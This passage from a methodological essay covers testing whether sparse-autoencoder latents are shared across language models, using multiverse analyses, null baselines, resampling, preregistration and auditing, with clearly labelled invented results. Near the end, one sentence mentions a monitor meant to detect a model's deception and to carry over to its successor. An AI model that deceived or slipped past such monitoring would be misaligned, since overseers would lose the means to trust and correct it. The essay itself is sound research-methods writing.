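Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) used a similar reference in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. For each of 162 vision models, they reduced the model's arrangement of 22,248 images to 50 dimensions, then scored how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. The highest score was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. Independent runs on a single model typically reached only 0.84, so 0.54 is 64% of the attainable score.

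The group counts an analysis as supporting the claim if $R$, averaged over the 25 seed pairs, is at least 0.5. This threshold is one reading of "mostly", and another group could defend a higher one. If $S_{\text{same}}$ exceeds $S_0$ by less than 10 percentage points, the group records "no result", because dividing by such a small gap magnifies noise and makes $R$ meaningless.

### Listing the choices and their published precedents

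Like Mahale, the group takes its options from published work, which protects against inventing options that favour one answer.

| Choice | Options in the illustration | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | ReLU with an L1 penalty, TopK, JumpReLU | Gerasimov and colleagues compared these and two others |
| Width | 16,384 or 32,768 latents | Gerasimov and colleagues used both |
| Seed | Five per model, architecture and width | Suvorikova and colleagues and Li each used five |
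| Similarity | Correlation of activations; decoder cosine after a linear map from A to B; similarity of effects on the next-token scores | Lan and colleagues for the first, Kim and colleagues for linear maps between models, Li for effects |
| Cutoff | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.7 is the usual value, and Peng and colleagues tried 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Matching | Nearest neighbour, one-to-one | Gerasimov and colleagues tested both |
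| Frequency filter | Keep all latents, or only those active on at least 20 tokens per million | Cao and colleagues' minimum for Gemma-2-2B works out at 23 per million |
| Corpus | Two collections of general web text | Mahner and colleagues repeated their analysis on a second set of images |

The last five rows multiply to 3 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 120. The 0.9 cutoff is slightly beyond Peng and colleagues' range, but Wang and colleagues reported a share above 0.95, so a strict option has precedent too.

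Choices that each have a precedent can still be unreasonable in combination. Short and colleagues ask whether a whole sequence of choices would survive peer review if it were the only one in the paper. Their example is an aggressive rule for removing outliers, which may be fine in general but not for a small sample and a complicated model. In this analysis, the risky combination is a small corpus with no frequency filter. A latent that is active on three tokens can correlate almost perfectly with another by chance, so the group needs a corpus large enough for the unfiltered analyses to make sense. The *Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool*, a web application based on these guidelines, helps researchers define such sequences one by one.

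Two details outside the grid also need care. The ten SAEs for each architecture and width should all start from different seeds, because shared starting weights can create agreement. If models A and B had different tokenizers, they might not receive the same inputs. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), which compares attention heads across model families, handles this by defining each test text without reference to any tokenizer and keeping only the texts that fit every model's length limit. A study of latents would still have to align the tokens.

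### Removing options that change the question

The claim is about how many latents have a counterpart, so the grid excludes several reasonable options that measure something else. SVCCA and RSA compare how latents are arranged, and a crosscoder assumes a common activation pattern from the start. Lan and colleagues' rule keeps only pairs that share a keyword among their top tokens. This removes failed matches from the denominator, so the result describes pairs that already agree.

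Weighting latents by energy also shifts the analysis from counting latents to measuring their activity, which can change the result substantially. Suvorikova and colleagues tested whether SAEs of a small story-writing model disagreed more on stories about families than on stories about animals. With the same matrix of activation similarities, the difference was 15.0 standard errors when they weighted latents by energy and 1.5 when they weighted them equally. One-to-one matching gave 1.1 and nearest-neighbour matching gave 6.9. They warn against using these figures to rank the methods as tests of one hypothesis, since the methods estimate different quantities.

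By that standard, the three similarity measures are a problem too. They define sameness differently, by activity, direction or effect, so Del Giudice and Gangestad's classification of choices would not treat them as equivalent. The group keeps all three because researchers seldom specify which one they mean when they publish universality claims, but it reports them separately, as three multiverses of 6,000 specifications each. A group whose claim concerned only activation patterns would run just 6,000 specifications. The SAE architectures are harder to classify because nobody knows which one recovers a model's features best, so the group also reports results for each architecture.

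Some combinations are duplicates. Mahale varied the type of corrupted prompt only for the five ablation methods that use corrupted prompts, because the other two would have given the same circuit every time. The illustration would also contain duplicates if the group fitted the linear map once and used it for both corpora. The corpus would then affect the decoder comparison only through the frequency filter, and without the filter 1,500 of the 18,000 specifications would repeat others exactly. Fitting a separate map on each corpus avoids this.

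### Where the compute goes

Training takes most of the compute. If each SAE trains on a billion tokens, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiments, 60 SAEs need 60 billion. The 120 analyses of each pair use six similarity matrices, one for each combination of measure and corpus. Changing the cutoff, matching rule or filter means recounting matches in an existing matrix.

| Addition to the design | New SAEs | New specifications |
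|---|---|---|
| A sixth cutoff | 0 | 3,600 |
| A third corpus | 0 | 9,000 |
| A third width | 30 | 9,000 |
| A sixth seed | 12 | 7,920 |

A grid can therefore look thorough while hardly varying the SAEs. A study with one SAE per model could reach 18,000 specifications by trying more cutoffs and filters, but it still could not measure the effect of the seed.

Of the choices that take little compute, the measure based on effects takes the most, because the group has to remove latents and rerun the rest of the model. Li suggests screening pairs by the error at the SAE's own layer before running the output test. For pairs from two different models, the screen would have to use the mapped directions, so the group should check on a random sample of pairs that it does not discard good matches.

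If the budget does not cover 60 SAEs, it is better to cut seeds evenly than to drop an architecture or a width. Using three seeds instead of five would require 36 SAEs and leave 54 pairs, or 6,480 specifications. Three seeds are enough for a rough estimate of how much the seed matters. All 120 analyses should stay, since removing them saves little.

Sampling works better than a grid for settings that can take any value, such as the sparsity penalty or the number of training tokens. Bell and colleagues' procedure would suit such settings. It takes its first settings from a Sobol sequence, which covers a range more evenly than random draws do. A group that uses it for SAEs should train with several seeds at some of the settings, because the method requires an estimate of how much of the variation is noise.

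### Why 18,000 specifications are not 18,000 observations

The 18,000 results come from 60 dictionaries, two corpora and two models. Averaging over seeds leaves 720 distinct analyses, each repeated on 25 pairs. The pairs are not independent because they reuse the same ten dictionaries.

Suppose that in one analysis the peculiarities of each dictionary shift the score by a standard deviation of 0.03, and each pair adds noise of 0.01. With $k$ seeds per model, the average over all pairs has a standard error of

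$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03^2 + 0.03^2}{k} + \frac{0.01^2}{k^2}}$$

For five seeds this is 0.019. Treating the 25 pairs as independent would give 0.009, less than half the correct figure. Using three seeds, as in the smaller design above, would raise the correct figure to 0.025.

The mistake is larger for the whole grid. Dividing the same spread by the square root of 18,000 gives a standard error of 0.0003 for the grand average. If the 120 analyses of a pair rise and fall together, the true standard error is about 0.008, or 24 times as large.

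Comparing two dictionaries of 16,384 latents each also does not provide 16,384 independent tests, because the latents in each dictionary were learned together. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* describes this problem for attention heads in the same layer and calls it pseudoreplication, which means treating related measurements as independent. To address it, the paper shuffles labels only within each layer, so that the comparison keeps the layer's structure.

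Mahale computed no p-value across specifications for this reason, and notes that the intervals around the flip rate describe uncertainty only within the grid. For the universality claim, the group needs to know what would happen with new seeds and new text, so it resamples at those two levels:

1. Leave out one of A's five dictionaries, recompute $R$ from the rest, and repeat for each of the five. Do the same for B.
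2. For each model, calculate $\frac{4}{5}\sum_i (R_{-i} - \bar{R})^2$, where $R_{-i}$ is the result without dictionary $i$ and $\bar{R}$ is the average of the five results. The sum for the two models is the variance due to seeds.
3. Draw whole documents at random with replacement, use the same draw for all dictionary pairs, and recompute $R$. The variance over many draws is the variance due to documents.
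4. Add the two variances and take the square root.

Step 1 does not resample dictionaries because drawing five seeds with replacement would repeat at least one dictionary 96% of the time. A repeated dictionary would match itself perfectly and inflate $S_{\text{same}}$. Mahale had a similar problem and reported no intervals for groups of only two to five specifications.

Step 3 draws whole documents because neighbouring tokens are related, but it can still fail when a few rare documents have a large influence. Suvorikova and colleagues simulated this situation and found that intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so much less often.

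Their comparison of family and animal stories shows how much variation across seeds can matter. With five seeds, variation across documents gave a standard error of 0.0018, and variation across seeds gave 0.0038. The estimated difference was 0.026 either way, but the interval based on seeds was nearly three times as wide as the one based on documents. Together the two sources give a standard error of 0.0042, and using four times as many documents would lower this only to 0.0039.

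### What two models can support

However often the group resamples seeds and documents, it has still studied only two models, A and B. If $R$ is 0.8, the group may write that A and B share most of the features these SAEs find reproducibly. To claim that language models in general share most of their features, it would need to examine more than this one pair.

Findings about SAEs can fail to carry over from one model to another. Suvorikova and colleagues trained 20 SAEs on the small story model, and all 190 pairs disagreed more on family stories than on animal stories. When they repeated the comparison with ten seeds on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and a larger story model, the interval for this difference included zero in all three.

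A general claim needs evidence from many models, and the analysis should test whether the result holds when those models are resampled. Mahner and colleagues recomputed their scores with random sets of 32 of their 162 models, and the new ranking correlated 0.97 with the original. Leaving out entire model families lowered the correlation to 0.83, and switching to photographs of cluttered scenes lowered it to 0.81. Leaving out families is the more demanding test of the model set because a random fifth of the models usually still includes relatives of those left out. Even so, 99 of the 162 models were convolutional networks, and Mahner and colleagues define universality relative to the set they studied.

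In the illustration, each extra model would need 30 more SAEs. Ten models would need 300 and form 45 pairs, but those pairs would include only ten independent models, or fewer if several belong to one family. A smaller addition is a second training run of model A from a new seed. Without it, the group cannot tell whether a low $R$ is due to the difference between A and B or would appear between any two training runs.

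### A null curve from mismatched texts

The group gets $S_0$ by breaking the link between the models' inputs and running everything again:

1. Cut the corpus into passages of equal length. Pair each passage in A with a different passage in B, and keep the tokens in order within each passage.
2. Refit the linear map on the mismatched passages and recompute every similarity.
3. Run all 720 analyses with the same mismatch and record the shared fractions.
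4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 a few hundred times. The average for each analysis is its $S_0$, and the sorted results of each repetition form one null curve.

Using the same mismatch for all 720 analyses preserves the correlations among their results, which Simonsohn and colleagues' joint test depends on. The linear map should be refitted for each mismatch, because a map fitted to the correct pairs would carry the relationship into data that are supposed to be unrelated.

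Keeping tokens in order also controls for agreement that comes from position rather than from what the text says. For example, a latent that is active on the first token of every passage will match its counterpart even when the passages differ. This agreement is included in $S_0$, so it does not count toward $R$.

Every analysis needs its own $S_0$. Mahner and colleagues had to correct each dimension separately because their dimensions contain no negative numbers. Any two dimensions therefore have some positive similarity, and this similarity is higher for dimensions with large values for many images. Uncentred activation similarity has the same problem.

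Mismatched texts cannot show that the similarity comes from training. To test this, the group could train five SAEs of one architecture and width on a randomly initialised copy of each model, which adds ten runs. Lan and colleagues included a smaller control of this kind, comparing SAEs from Pythia-70M with SAEs from a randomised version of it.

### Reading three invented results

Suppose the group uses this design to test three claims, each about a different pair of models. The figures below are averaged over seeds, so each claim has 720 results.

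| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest $R$ | 0.68–0.94 | 0.22–0.90 | 0.11–0.90 |
| Average $R$ | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Analyses with $R$ of at least 0.5 | 720 | 240 | 369 |
| **Average by similarity measure** | | | |
| Activation | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Decoder direction | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Effect on output | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| **Average by cutoff** | | | |
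| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| **Share of variance** | | | |
| Similarity measure | 35% | 97% | 2% |
| Cutoff | 35% | 2% | 97% |
| All other choices | 29% | 1% | 1% |

To split the variance, the group takes the average $R$ for each option of a choice, squares its difference from the overall average, and averages the squares. For the similarity measure in claim 2, the differences are 0.30, −0.12 and −0.18, so the average square is 0.0456, which is 97% of the variance of all 720 results (0.0471). The variance can be split this way because each option of one choice occurs equally often with each option of every other choice.

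In these invented results, the effects of the choices add up, but real choices can interact. For example, the cutoff might matter only for one similarity measure. Bell and colleagues therefore report two figures for each setting, one for its effect alone and one that includes its interactions. If the second figure is much larger, averages by option are misleading, and the group should tabulate the two choices together.

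**Claim 1 holds in every specification.** Its specification curve slopes gently and stays above 0.5, and the average is at least 0.76 for every option. The similarity measure and the cutoff each account for 35% of the variance, but the standard deviation is only 0.05, so there is little variance to explain. For this reason, a report should always give the total spread alongside shares of variance.

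**Claim 2 holds under one definition of sameness.** Four positions on its curve are enough to show this:

| Position on the curve | $R$ | Similarity measure | Cutoff | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.22 | Effect on output | 0.9 | TopK |
| 480 | 0.48 | Decoder direction | 0.5 | ReLU |
| 481 | 0.70 | Activation | 0.9 | TopK |
| 720 (highest) | 0.90 | Activation | 0.5 | ReLU |

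The curve jumps from 0.48 to 0.70 between neighbouring positions, and all 240 results after the jump use activations. The overall average of 0.50 falls inside this gap, so no analysis produced it. The group can report that the two models have latents active on the same inputs, but most of these latents differ in direction and in their effect on the output. If the claim was about activation patterns from the start, the results support it. For someone who wants to carry an intervention from one model to the other, the relevant figure is 0.32.

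**Support for claim 3 depends mainly on the cutoff.** All 288 analyses with a cutoff of 0.5 or 0.6 support the claim, and none of the 288 with 0.8 or 0.9 do. At 0.7, 81 of 144 support it, but that split means very little if variation across seeds and documents gives $R$ a standard error of 0.02, because most results at this cutoff are then too close to 0.5 to tell which side they fall on.

Reporting that 51% of specifications support claim 3 would be a poor summary, because the percentage depends on how many cutoffs the group chose on each side of 0.7. A better summary would give $R$ as a function of the cutoff. Evidence from outside the grid might justify one cutoff over another. For example, the group could test whether matched latents pass Li's output test, or whether people give them the same explanation, and find the cutoff at which agreement starts to fail.

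Flip rates support the same conclusion. For claim 2, 45% of pairs of analyses disagree, and fixing the similarity measure reduces this to zero. For claim 3, fixing the cutoff reduces the share that disagree from 50% to 10%.

*IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes readings that focus on the estimates, such as their range or average, from those that focus on which specifications produce them. It argues that most researchers who write about the method favour the second, but that the usual plots do not support it well. That seems right for a curve with 720 points, where a reader can see the height immediately but has to search the rows beneath for a pattern. In Mahale's specification curve, one evaluation metric forms a solid band in those rows, while the rows for the seeds show no structure. Tables of averages by option make these patterns much easier to find.

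Rohrer and colleagues describe a proposal by Hall and colleagues to treat every result in a multiverse as possible, however often it occurs. Under this proposal, claims 2 and 3 are unsettled and claim 1 is not. This avoids treating the number of specifications that give a result as evidence for it, but a single bad option is enough to unsettle any claim, so the approach works only if every option in the grid is defensible.

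### Signs that a grid is misleading

A padded grid contains many near-copies of one analysis. Suppose the group added two more ways of comparing activations to the grid for claim 2, and both gave about the same results as the first. The grid would grow to 1,200 analyses, 720 of them supporting the claim, and support would rise from 33% to 60% without any new evidence. Two options that give almost identical results throughout the grid are a sign of padding. The two matching rules in the illustration may be near-copies, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that they gave nearly the same matches between SAEs on one model.

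Padding a multiverse with unjustified models can also exaggerate disagreement. According to Rohrer and colleagues, Auspurg found that much of the variability in one set of multiverse analyses came from models that were unjustified once she clearly defined the quantity to estimate.

Analyses that give no result can skew the remaining results if they cluster under certain options. In Mahale's study, the rule for selecting circuits discarded 0.3% of specifications for one metric and 63%, 68% and 78% for the other three. The first metric made up a quarter of the planned grid but 52% of the results. In the illustration, this could happen at high cutoffs, where even SAEs on the same model may share too few latents to give a usable $R$. If claim 3 lost 120 analyses at a cutoff of 0.9 and 60 at 0.8, its support would rise from 51% to 68%, because all of the lost analyses were unfavourable. The group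 should therefore publish the number of results for each option and report "no result" as a separate category.

The dictionaries being compared can also differ in size after filtering. Suppose the frequency filter leaves 15,000 latents in a dictionary of A and 6,000 in one of B. One-to-one matching can then match at most 40% of A's latents, as happens with unequal widths. Dividing by $S_{\text{same}}$ does not correct for this, because two dictionaries of the same model will usually have similar sizes and no such limit. Two warning signs are a large gap between the shared fractions from A to B and from B to A, and an $R$ that rises and falls with the number of latents that pass the filter.

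Mahale found that circuit size had distorted three pooled results: the flip rate, the comparison with random circuits, and a test of whether the written statements differed more than the circuits' behaviour did. In that test, the statements differed more by 33 percentage points when all sizes were pooled. When each size was analysed separately, the gap was below the planned threshold of 10 points for six of the ten sizes, and negative for five of those six. A group that sees this pattern should report results for dictionaries of similar size alongside the pooled figure.

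Pooling raw scores from measures with different chance baselines can reverse a comparison. Suppose one measure gives a shared fraction of 45%, compared with 30% for mismatched texts and 50% for SAEs on the same model. A second measure gives 30%, compared with 1% and 35%. The first looks more favourable to universality on raw scores, but its $R$ is lower, at 15/20 = 0.75 compared with 29/34 = 0.85 for the second. A curve of raw fractions would sort these analyses mainly by their baselines. The group can detect this by plotting the null curve with the specifications in the same order as the real one. If the two curves rise together, much of the slope comes from chance.

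## Fixing choices in advance and judging published claims

A multiverse analysis shows how a result varies over a grid of specifications, but researchers still have to choose the grid. The research group in the previous section also chose the threshold of 0.5 and the rule for recording "no result". If the group had made these choices after looking at the similarities, it could have steered the outcome, and its specification curve would have looked just as thorough. Researchers can guard against this by committing to their choices before they see any results.

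### Plans, held-out seeds and hidden labels

Pre-registration means specifying what you will do and what you expect to find before you carry out a study, as van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer explain in *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021). According to *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), researchers who pre-register usually post a time-stamped plan on a public website, follow it as closely as possible and report any departures. For the claim about models A and B, the plan would contain the grid, the formula for $R$ and the threshold. The group could then no longer add near-copies of an option after seeing that it was favourable.

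Held-out data protect against a different problem, which is fitting the procedure to particular dictionaries. All 18,000 specifications in the illustration use the same 60 dictionaries, so comparing specifications can't show whether a threshold only happens to suit those dictionaries, but testing the finished procedure on new seeds would. Nobody can know what an SAE will learn from a new seed before training it, so the procedure can't be fitted to that SAE in advance. One held-out seed would require only 12 more SAEs. A claim about other models would need held-out models too.

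In a blind analysis, the analyst makes decisions without seeing the labels that would reveal which decision helps. Suppose a colleague removes the names from the ten dictionaries of one architecture and width. They form 45 pairs, of which 25 compare A with B and 20 compare two seeds of one model. The analyst decides which dictionaries trained badly and which latents to filter out before learning which pairs are which. No grid of analysis choices lists every judgement of this kind. If A and B differ greatly, the pairs will form two obvious groups and the analyst can guess the labels, so blinding works best when the difference is small.

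### What registered reports changed in psychology

In a registered report, reviewers assess the study plan before the researchers collect data. If the reviewers approve it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result. This keeps negative results from going unpublished, which a multiverse analysis alone cannot do. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and over 300 journals now offer it.

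*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Some of this gap could arise because researchers choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt.

Parapsychology is a useful comparison because most scientists would agree that extrasensory perception and similar powers do not exist. If they don't, about 5% of tests should be significant. *Registered reports*, an analysis of early examples from that field, found significant results in 28.4% of tests in ordinary papers and 8.4% in registered ones. The 95% interval includes 5% for the registered papers (4.0% to 16.8%) but not for the ordinary papers, where it starts at 21.5%.

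A plan without peer review may achieve much less than one with it. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 pre-registered psychology studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 similar studies that had no plan. The pre-registered studies typically had larger samples, but they did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects. Two earlier comparisons had found fewer positive results in pre-registered studies (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%), but both included registered reports in that group. The difference matters for interpretability because a plan there is usually a dated file that no reviewer has approved.

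### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

A time stamp is especially weak protection when the model is already public, because a researcher can run the analysis privately, keep the settings that work, and then register them. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a remedy for studies that use language models to label data. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it along with criteria for which future models qualify, and runs it on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

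They tested this on two questions with known answers. The first was what share of peer reviews from 2020 came from AI, and the answer should be zero. The second was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two arbitrary days, and the answer should be half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 14 existing models, registered the experiment, and then tested six models released afterwards. Across all 20 models, when a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next in 73.9% of cases for reviews and 72.7% for diets. On the first model released after registration, six of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model did not produce one.

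The result for diets is weaker evidence about prompts than it seems. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day for at least 53% of 100 pairs. A model that guessed at random would reach this threshold about 31% of the time, so if every model guessed at random, about 69% of the false effects found in one model would not appear in the next. The protocol is still useful because it should block results that arise by chance as well as engineered ones.

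Universality claims suit this protocol well because they are partly predictions about models nobody has examined. A group could fix its SAE recipe, grid and threshold using models A and B, then repeat the comparison with the next suitable open model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, argue that AI researchers describe finished models in great detail but, apart from training loss, rarely predict their properties before training.

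Each new model in the illustration needs 30 more SAEs, and training them on a very large model takes a lot of compute. Plans and hidden labels need no extra compute, and they are most valuable to a group that can train only one dictionary per model. Such a group cannot measure how much the seed or width matters, but it can show that it did not choose them based on the results they gave.

### Frozen thresholds in recent interpretability papers

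Several interpretability papers from 2026 set numerical requirements in advance, and some of these requirements kept weak results from looking like successes. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each analysis by when the researchers settled its rules, distinguishing pre-registered tests from exploratory ones and pilots. One pre-registered test found a gain of 6.4 percentage points on variants of a set of maths problems, but the plan required 8.25, so the paper lists the outcome as "UNCLEAR". *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) required a pattern in the interactions between latents removed together to appear in at least three of four models. It appeared only in Gemma-2-9B, so it failed the paper's test of generality.

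Li set the cutoffs for the cosine rule in a separate development setting, then fixed them before the main runs, along with the 0.25 tolerance, two controls and three comparisons. A dagger marks everything added later. The first comparison, between matched pairs and controls, succeeded. The second tested whether the output test's results on two halves of the images agreed with each other clearly more often than with the cosine rule's results. The difference met Li's preset margin in only one of three settings, by a single pair in 2,560, and in none of them on new images. The third was inconclusive because the available annotations named too few features to show whether matched features kept their names.

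Planning can leave room for the exploration a young field needs, though many researchers worry that it doesn't. Li added the best predictor, the error at the SAE's own layer, later, labelled it as a later addition, and tested it again, with all rules frozen, on 128 further latents from each SAE. It made 32 to 38 wrong predictions per setting, compared with 58 to 63 for the planned cosine rule. The second sample showed that its advantage was not confined to the latents that had suggested it.

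*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and found no difference in novelty or creativity.

### When the frozen choice is a poor one

A choice fixed in advance can still be a poor one. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied when an SAE merges related concepts, such as apple and banana, into a single fruit direction. They preregistered a measure that scores individual inputs, but its baseline turned out to be $1/K$ for a family of $K$ concepts. A family of three starts at 33% and a family of ten at 10%, regardless of what the SAE has learned.

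They disclosed the problem, developed a new measure on 50 families, froze it, and tested it on families they had not used. At layer 6 of Pythia-160M, the predicted correlation was −0.681 in the original families and −0.605 in the new ones. At layer 11, it was −0.933 and −0.914, respectively. The new measure used a different kind of direction at each layer, which would look suspicious without the test on new families, especially because the layer 6 version did not beat a shuffled baseline at layer 11 (p = 0.108).

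Before Mahale locked the plan, a trial on six cells of the grid showed that the rule for selecting circuits discarded specifications unevenly across metrics. Mahale disclosed this but kept the rule, which later discarded more than half of the specifications. A pilot is most useful if researchers revise the plan when they find a fault. If they cannot tell which option is better, they can register a small multiverse instead of choosing one. Mahale also drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome, which makes it harder to present either result as a surprise.

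Plans also miss ordinary mistakes. Khaous and Wisniewski registered ten predictions for their vowel study. Five failed, four held only in part and one went untested. No outside record confirms when they made two of the predictions. Their plan did prevent one error. They found a correlation near −0.9 that seemed to support a prediction, but the correlation would have been large whatever the data contained. An addendum written three days earlier had specified a test with the number of rows held fixed, and that test found nothing.

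The plan did not prevent a processing error that made an effect four times too large in one language, and that effect motivated an early draft for six weeks. The software tests also turned out to have been passing because the test suite contained no tests. Someone has to rerun or inspect the analysis to find errors like these, and few people have much incentive to do that for a published paper.

### A call for auditing

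In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), Lan, Oozeer and colleagues want the field to organise such checks. Their main example concerns the group operations described earlier. Chughtai and colleagues explained the networks' algorithm in terms of matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues proposed a competing explanation based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. Both papers had passed peer review. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found that each explanation was partly correct, and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare directly.

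This matters for universality because Chughtai and colleagues argued for its weak form on the grounds that every network fitted their description of the algorithm. If that description needs revising, so does the account of what the networks share. However, the example supports re-analysis more than guidelines, since new research resolved the conflict.

The proposal has three parts. A public platform would collect replications, negative results and criticisms that do not fit in papers, and researchers could comment on them at any time. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, such as checking whether latents reappear across several SAE runs. Software would trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions it depends on, and warn readers if any of them fails.

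Suppose researchers claim to have found the components that a medical model uses to flag heart attacks. Auditors reproduce the results, but notice that the researchers measured success only by the probability of the answer "urgent". Restoring one component raises this probability from 20% to 30%, but also raises the probability of "non-urgent" from 20% to 30%, while irrelevant words become less likely. The component therefore does not help the model choose between the two answers, even though it seems important by the researchers' measure. Several components fail the audit for this kind of reason, so the central claim does not hold.

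Lan, Oozeer and colleagues address the objections that standards could stifle a fast-moving field or entrench bad practice. They reply that guidelines should cover only minimum requirements, remain open to revision, and never count as proof of correctness. Khaous and Wisniewski's experience supports the need for revision, since the checklist they were following lacked several important items until they made the mistakes those items would have prevented. The platform is untested and has no users yet.

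Another objection is that practical usefulness matters more than finding the one correct set of features. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards "pragmatic interpretability", which improves methods against measurable proxies instead of trying to explain the model. If a monitor built on one model also detects deception in that model's successor, its users may not care whether the two models share individual latents. That is reasonable, but the monitor's developers should then report its accuracy on models they did not use to build it, rather than the fraction of latents the models share. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should state which quantity a claim concerns, because a method can succeed on one quantity and fail on another. For example, a researcher may be able to read a concept from an activation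 but not control the model by changing that activation.

### Ten questions for a universality claim

Readers can check much of this themselves. The table applies ten questions to the average correlation of 0.74 that Wang and colleagues reported between Pythia's latents and their best matches in Mamba.

| Question | Answer for the 0.74 |
|---|---|
| What do the networks share, and across what difference between them? | Activation patterns, across two architectures |
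| Would other inputs or another similarity score change the figure? | Open. It uses a million tokens and compares when latents are active, not their effects on the output |
| How did the researchers pair the latents? | They took the best match in Mamba for each Pythia latent and let matches repeat. The reverse search gives higher scores |
| How much depends on a cutoff? | An average needs none, but only a little over 30% of latents score above 0.95 |
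| What do repeated runs score? | 0.81 for new SAEs on the same model, and 0.76 for a second Pythia model |
| What would untrained networks score? | Open |
| Did the comparisons have an equal chance of a high score? | No. Mamba offers twice as many candidates as the second Pythia model |
| How many SAE widths and models does the figure cover? | One width and one pair of architectures |
| Which latents produce the highest scores? | Mostly those that respond to single tokens |
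| Which choices did the researchers fix in advance? | Open, though they also report the less convenient details above |

The comparison with repeated runs is the strongest evidence, but the most important gap is the lack of a score for untrained networks. Using these averages in the formula for $R$ from the previous section, with 0.81 as the score for a single model, gives $R$ = 0.44/0.51 = 0.86 if SAEs on untrained versions of the two models scored 0.3. If they scored 0.6, $R$ would be 0.14/0.21 = 0.67. A high score for untrained models is plausible because their latents also tend to respond to single tokens.

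Until someone runs that control, the figure supports only the claim that, on this text, Pythia's latents have matches in Mamba that are active on similar inputs, and that these matches are on average almost as close as the matches in a second Pythia model.
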